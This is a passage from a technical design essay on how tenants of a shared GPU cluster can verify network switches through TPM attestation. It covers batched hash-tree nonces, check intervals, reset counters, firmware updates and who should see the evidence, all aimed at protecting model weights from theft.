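The TPM's register values can't replace the keys, because identical switches produce identical values. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a design for proving that a confidential VM runs on a cloud provider's hardware, suggests a public registry of attestation keys that would reveal duplicates. If there were such a registry for switches, tenants in two clusters could discover that the operator had put the same switch on both their lists.

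The tenant also downloads the manufacturer's revocation list and the reference values for each approved software release. Google Cloud keeps copies of the keys and revocation lists on its verifiers' machines, so checks never have to wait for an outside service. Downloading these files at the tenant's own office also keeps the operator from interfering with them.

### One round of checks

Every hour, the tenant and the operator go through these steps:

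1. The tenant generates a random 32-byte nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to the operator's relay program.
2. The relay collects the nonces of all tenants that want a check, combines them into a single 32-byte value *R*, and sends *R* to the 96 switches.
3. Each switch's TPM signs a quote that covers *R*, the boot measurements and the TPM's counters.
4. The relay returns the 96 quotes to each tenant, with a short proof that *R* includes that tenant's nonce.
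5. The tenant checks the proof. For each quote, it then checks the signature, the certificate, the revocation list and the value of *R*.
6. The tenant compares the boot measurements with the reference values, and the counters with those from the previous round.

The deadline for answers is one minute, which leaves no time for a cleanup if a switch needs several minutes to reboot.

The operator can usually leave out the boot logs. Fedorkow and colleagues note that a verifier doesn't need the log if a register holds a known good value, so the tenant has to ask for it only when a value doesn't match.

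A tenant should test its verifier by giving it a quote with the wrong *R*. The nonce is in a part of the quote called ExtraData. A verifier that checks the signature but never compares ExtraData with the value it expects could accept an old quote. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports this kind of weakness in Project Veraison, open-source software for building verifiers.

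### One quote for all the tenants

TPMs produce quotes slowly. *Improving the Scalability of Platform Attestation* (Stumpf, Katzenbeisser and Eckert, 2008) identified the TPM as the bottleneck when many requests arrive together. *Leveraging Attestation Techniques for Trust Establishment in Distributed Systems* (Stumpf, 2010) measured about one second per quote on the chips of that time. Newer hardware is somewhat faster. *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) reports 0.209 seconds for a hardware TPM, and *Proof of Cloud* found that quotes took around 0.55 seconds in a test of 500. The calculations here use 0.55 seconds, although a switch's TPM may differ from a server's.

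In Stumpf's solution, the TPM signs one hash of all the waiting nonces. Each requester receives this signed quote and the full list of nonces, finds its own nonce on the list and recalculates the hash. A request that arrives while the TPM is busy joins the next batch, so nobody waits for more than two signatures.

A hash tree does the same with a shorter proof. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, use one in a protocol that lets a time server answer many clients with a single signature. Adapted to switches, each tenant's nonce *nᵢ* becomes an entry at the bottom of the tree:

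*Lᵢ* = H(0 ‖ *nᵢ*)

The relay then joins the entries in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one value remains. With four tenants:

*P* = H(1 ‖ *L₀* ‖ *L₁*)

*Q* = H(1 ‖ *L₂* ‖ *L₃*)

*R* = H(1 ‖ *P* ‖ *Q*)

The tenant that sent *n₂* receives its position in the tree and two hashes, *L₃* and *P*. It calculates *L₂* from its own nonce, then *Q*, then *R*. If the result matches the *R* in the quotes, the relay included the tenant's nonce. The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a value higher in the tree as a tenant's entry.

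Nobody could have calculated *R* before the tenant generated *n₂*, so every switch that signed *R* signed it afterwards, even if the operator made up all the other nonces. *R* is 32 bytes long, so it fits in the nonce field of a TPM 2.0 quote. Putting a hash in that field is an old technique. *Secure Operations on Tree-Formed Verification Data* (2010) mentions earlier work that used it to attach other data to a quote.

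If *T* tenants each request their own quotes, the switches produce 96*T* quotes per round. With the tree, they produce 96, and each tenant also gets a proof of about log₂ *T* hashes. One proof covers all 96 switches because they all sign the same *R*. There can be at most 256 tenants, one per server.

| | 32 tenants | 256 tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes per round, separate requests | 3,072 | 24,576 |
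| Quotes per round, hash tree | 96 | 96 |
| Signing time per switch, separate requests | 17.6 seconds | 141 seconds |
| Signing time per switch, hash tree | 0.55 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| Proof for each tenant | 5 hashes (160 bytes) | 8 hashes (256 bytes) |

With 32 tenants and hourly checks, the operator could manage without the tree, since 17.6 seconds an hour is little work even for a TPM. The tree is more useful when all the tenants ask at once, for example after news of a break-in. With 256 tenants and separate requests, the last tenant would wait well over two minutes and would have to reject the answer as late.

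Stumpf also describes a method in which requesters send no nonces. A trusted third party issues a starting number with a timestamp, and the device hashes that number once more in each time interval to get the next nonce. This method is a poor fit for a tenant that distrusts the operator, because anyone who has the starting number can calculate future nonces. The operator could collect next week's quotes today, while the switches are clean. Stumpf defends against this by attesting the program that does the hashing, but an operator can ask its own switches for a quote over any nonce.

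### The time between checks

A quote describes a switch at the moment the switch signs it. With a checking interval *I* and a deadline *D*, a switch may sign one quote immediately and the next at the deadline, so consecutive quotes can be up to *I* + *D* apart. For hourly checks with a one-minute deadline, that is 61 minutes.

An intruder could use this gap to start altered software and then restore the approved version. That takes two reboots. If each takes five minutes, the altered software can run for up to 51 minutes between hourly checks. The following table applies the same assumptions to other intervals in a 54-day training run:

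| Interval | Longest gap between quotes | Longest time altered software could run | Quotes from 96 switches in 54 days | Share of each TPM's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours 1 minute | 23 hours 51 minutes | 5,184 | 0.0006% |
| 1 hour | 61 minutes | 51 minutes | 124,416 | 0.015% |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | None | 1,492,992 | 0.18% |

If checks run every five minutes, the two reboots take longer than the time between checks, so the intruder would miss one. The tenant should measure the actual reboot time before choosing an interval, because some switches may restart much faster.

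Frequent checks do not detect an intruder who takes over the running software without a reboot, and the design by Fedorkow and colleagues does not include continuous checks of software in memory. The port-copying rule from the earlier example would also pass the checks, however often they ran.

### What the reset counter reveals

A TPM counts how often it has restarted and includes this count in the signed quote. According to *A Ridiculiously Short Intro into Device Attestation*, a slide presentation, the count starts when somebody clears the chip, normally during the device's first setup.

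Suppose spine 7 reports 17 resets at 10:00. If it still reports 17 at 11:00, it hasn't rebooted, and the boot measurements apply to the whole hour. If it reports 18, it has rebooted once. The 10:00 quote covers the boot before the restart and the 11:00 quote covers the boot after it, so the tenant has still seen every boot.

A count of 19 means the switch started twice, and no quote covers the boot in between. In general, if the count rises by *k*, the tenant has missed *k* − 1 boots. The tenant may learn this only after the damage is done, since a recording port could copy a large model in seconds, but it will know which hour to investigate and which switch's logs to ask for.

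The operator can avoid missed boots by requesting a quote after every restart, before the switch carries traffic again. Each extra quote also needs a nonce, so the tenant should provide a service that issues one on request at any hour.

If the count falls, somebody has cleared the TPM, and the tenant should treat the switch as a new device. A dishonest operator could clear the chip and restart it until the count returned to 17, but hourly checks would leave little time for this.

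The quote also includes a reading from a clock that counts the total time the TPM has been on. If the clock advances by only 50 minutes between quotes taken an hour apart, the switch was probably without power for about ten minutes, perhaps because someone unplugged it. This is weaker evidence than the reset count, because a sudden power failure can set the clock back and the TPM standard lets the device's owner set it forward.

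### Updating firmware during a training run

A training run can last for months, so the operator will need to update switches before it ends. Without a plan, an ordinary update looks like an attack because it changes the measurements and raises the reset count.

The operator should announce which switches it will update, to which release, when, and how many times each will reboot. The tenant downloads the manufacturer's reference values for the new release. During the update, it accepts either release from the listed switches and only the old one from the rest. Each updated switch provides a new quote before it carries traffic, and its reset count should have risen by the announced number.

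After the update, the tenant stops accepting the old release. Otherwise an intruder could reinstall it to exploit a flaw that the update fixed. Google Cloud handles a similar problem by giving each machine a signed policy that lists the expected hardware and software. When the planned hardware or software changes, Google issues a new policy and revokes the old one.

Spines are easier to update than leaves. Taking one spine out of service removes 1/32 of the capacity between leaves, about 3%, and training continues. A leaf connects 32 GPUs, so taking it out stops the tenant's four servers there unless they also connect to another leaf. The operator should update leaves during a planned break, just after the tenant saves the weights.

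TCG's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025), from the industry group that maintains the TPM standard, explains that some TPMs have an endorsement key tied to the version of their own firmware and automatically replace it when that firmware changes. A tenant that recorded the old key might mistake the change for relay and substitution, so it should ask for the new certificate and confirm that the chain still leads to the manufacturer.

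### The operator's objections

The quotes reveal software versions, which could help one of the 32 tenants plan an attack, and boot logs can reveal more. *Privacy preserving remote attestation protocol* (2021) describes logs that contain the names and hashes of software components. But if a spine has run a release with a known serious flaw for three months, the tenants have at least as much reason to know as the operator has to withhold the information. Prompt updates reduce the risk to both the operator and the tenants, although every operator needs time to test a new release.

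The network's layout is less sensitive in this example, because anyone who knows that 64-port switches connect 2,048 endpoints in two levels can work out that there are 64 leaves and 32 spines. The serial numbers are more sensitive, since they might help someone impersonate the operator to the manufacturer's support staff. The operator could give tenants made-up names such as "spine 7" and show the matching serial numbers only to an auditor. In that case the auditor would also have to check the quotes, because the certificates contain the serial numbers.

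Other customers remain hidden as long as the quotes cover only boot software. The hashes in a tenant's proof come from random nonces, so they don't identify the tenants who sent those nonces. The proof's length roughly shows how many tenants took part, but the operator can hide this by always filling the tree to 256 entries with random numbers. Keeping customers hidden will become much harder if manufacturers add settings to the evidence, because a shared switch has settings for every customer.

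The load on the switches is small because each TPM signs one quote an hour, no matter how many tenants take part, and the chip that forwards packets does none of this work. A malicious tenant could still flood the relay with requests, so the operator should accept only one nonce per tenant per round.

The most serious objection is that a failed check could halt an expensive run for no good reason. Google Cloud says that most attestation failures in its data centers come from bugs in software rollouts. Hourly checks of 96 switches come to 2,304 a day. If one in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason, the tenant gets a false alarm about every four days, or about 12 during a 54-day run.

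When a check fails, the tenant should therefore repeat it with a new nonce before deciding whether to stop training. If a spine switch fails again, the operator can send the boot log and take the switch out of service, which removes about 3% of the capacity between leaves. If a leaf switch fails again, the tenant can save its work and move the training on four servers to spares. It should stop the whole run only for something worse, such as failures on several switches without an announced update, or a quote signed with a revoked key.

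Google Cloud's response to failures is a useful model. When a machine fails, Google gives it no customer jobs and tries to reinstall its software automatically. Google also stops a rollout when failures start to rise. But Google trusts its own account of what went wrong. A tenant who is told that a rollout bug caused the failure should ask for the boot log and check whether the unexpected entry belongs to a release the manufacturer has signed.

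### Who should see the evidence

The operator could send the tenant all the quotes, as in the design so far. The tenant then has to trust only the manufacturer for the boot checks, and can investigate an odd result itself. But this reveals the operator's exact software versions to every tenant that asks.

Property-based attestation reveals less, because the tenant learns that a switch has some agreed property, such as running a release the manufacturer still supports, but not which release it runs. Alsouri, Dagdelen and Katzenbeisser, in *Group-Based Attestation*, argue that reporting exact hashes causes privacy and scaling problems, and propose a group-based alternative. Here, the manufacturer could sign a list of all supported releases, and the result would show only that each switch runs one of them.

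A program still has to compare the quotes with that list. The operator would run this program in a confidential VM, and the tenant could attest the program, as with Cisco's enclave manager. *Proof of Cloud* suggests something similar for certificates that reveal where a VM is running. The VM would do the comparison and release only a yes or no.

The paper's other suggestion is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For switches, the statement might be that 96 different keys, all certified by the manufacturer, signed *R* together with measurements from supported releases. The tenant wouldn't need to trust a confidential VM, but somebody would have to build and test the proof system. *Proof of Cloud* expects the main difficulty to be persuading cloud providers to publish the data these proofs need.

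A yes-or-no answer is hard to act on, because the tenant can't tell from a "no" whether one switch has missed an update or an intruder has altered all 32 spines. The result should at least include the number of switches that failed, their roles and the number of missed boots.

The third arrangement uses an independent verifier, a company that receives the raw quotes and promises to keep them secret. It checks all 96 switches once per round for every tenant. Each tenant gets a signed result that contains its own nonce.

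| | All the quotes | Property-only result | Independent verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tenant learns about software | The exact release on each switch | Whether each switch has the agreed property | Whatever the contract allows |
| Whom the tenant trusts besides the manufacturer | Nobody | The maker of the processor that protects the VM, or the designers of the proof system | The verifier |
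| Who can investigate a failure | The tenant | Only the operator | The verifier |

*Attestation service for enforcing payload security policies in a data center* (Kelly, 2022), a Microsoft patent, describes a service that checks switches and routers, as well as servers, against a policy. In one version, a machine requesting a certificate sends its measurements to the certificate authority. The authority passes them to the attestation service, then issues or refuses the certificate based on the result. Different clusters can have different policies, and a device's firmware manifest can specify what to do after a failure.

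Kelly's service belongs to the data center's own management. If an outside company ran it, a switch that failed the policy couldn't get a certificate from that company, whatever the operator said. The certificates should also expire quickly. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a system for detecting cheating in computer games, gives each player's machine a short-lived signed token, and access ends unless the machine passes another check. For switches, a certificate might last two hours, so that one missed hourly round doesn't take a working spine out of service.

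An independent verifier is probably the best compromise for most tenants. It can check whether the same key appears on the lists from two different clusters. It can also send someone to match serial numbers to racks, which no tenant can do from a distance. It could keep the quotes for a year, so a tenant that later suspects a theft has records the operator can't rewrite.

The tenant has to trust this company. A verifier paid by the operator may be lenient, so the tenants should have a say in choosing and dismissing it. Its archive would also attract hackers, because it would show which clouds run outdated switches.

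### What the design leaves to trust

The design doesn't verify links, paths, settings or physical security. The tenant can close some of these gaps by contract now, but others need products that manufacturers don't yet offer to tenants.

| Subject | What the design proves | What the tenant still has to trust | Missing product feature or contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 96 different keys, all certified by the manufacturer, signed the quotes | The manufacturer certifies only keys inside its TPMs | A public register of attestation keys and revocations |
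| Boot software | The measured software matches an approved release | The release has no serious flaws, and the switching chip runs genuine firmware | Signed reports from the switching chip on every model; a deadline for security updates |
| Reboots | How many boots the tenant missed between two quotes | Nobody took over the running software without a reboot | Signed measurements of running programs; a quote after every boot, before the switch carries traffic |
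| Path | Nothing | The tenant's packets cross only the listed switches | Signed lists of neighboring devices; inspections that match serial numbers to racks |
| Settings | Nothing | The operator doesn't copy or redirect packets | Signed settings that hide other customers' entries; a ban on copying the tenant's traffic without its consent |
| Cables and hardware | Nothing | Nobody has tapped a fiber or opened a switch | Full-speed encryption with keys that only the tenant holds; a right to inspect the site |
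| Failed checks | A switch didn't produce an acceptable quote in time | The operator's explanation of the cause | Delivery of the boot log within an hour; agreed steps after a failure, and refunds for lost time |
| Confidential checking | The independent verifier signed a result for the tenant's nonce | The verifier is honest, competent and secure | Joint selection by the operator and tenants; liability for false results; storage of the quotes for later disputes |
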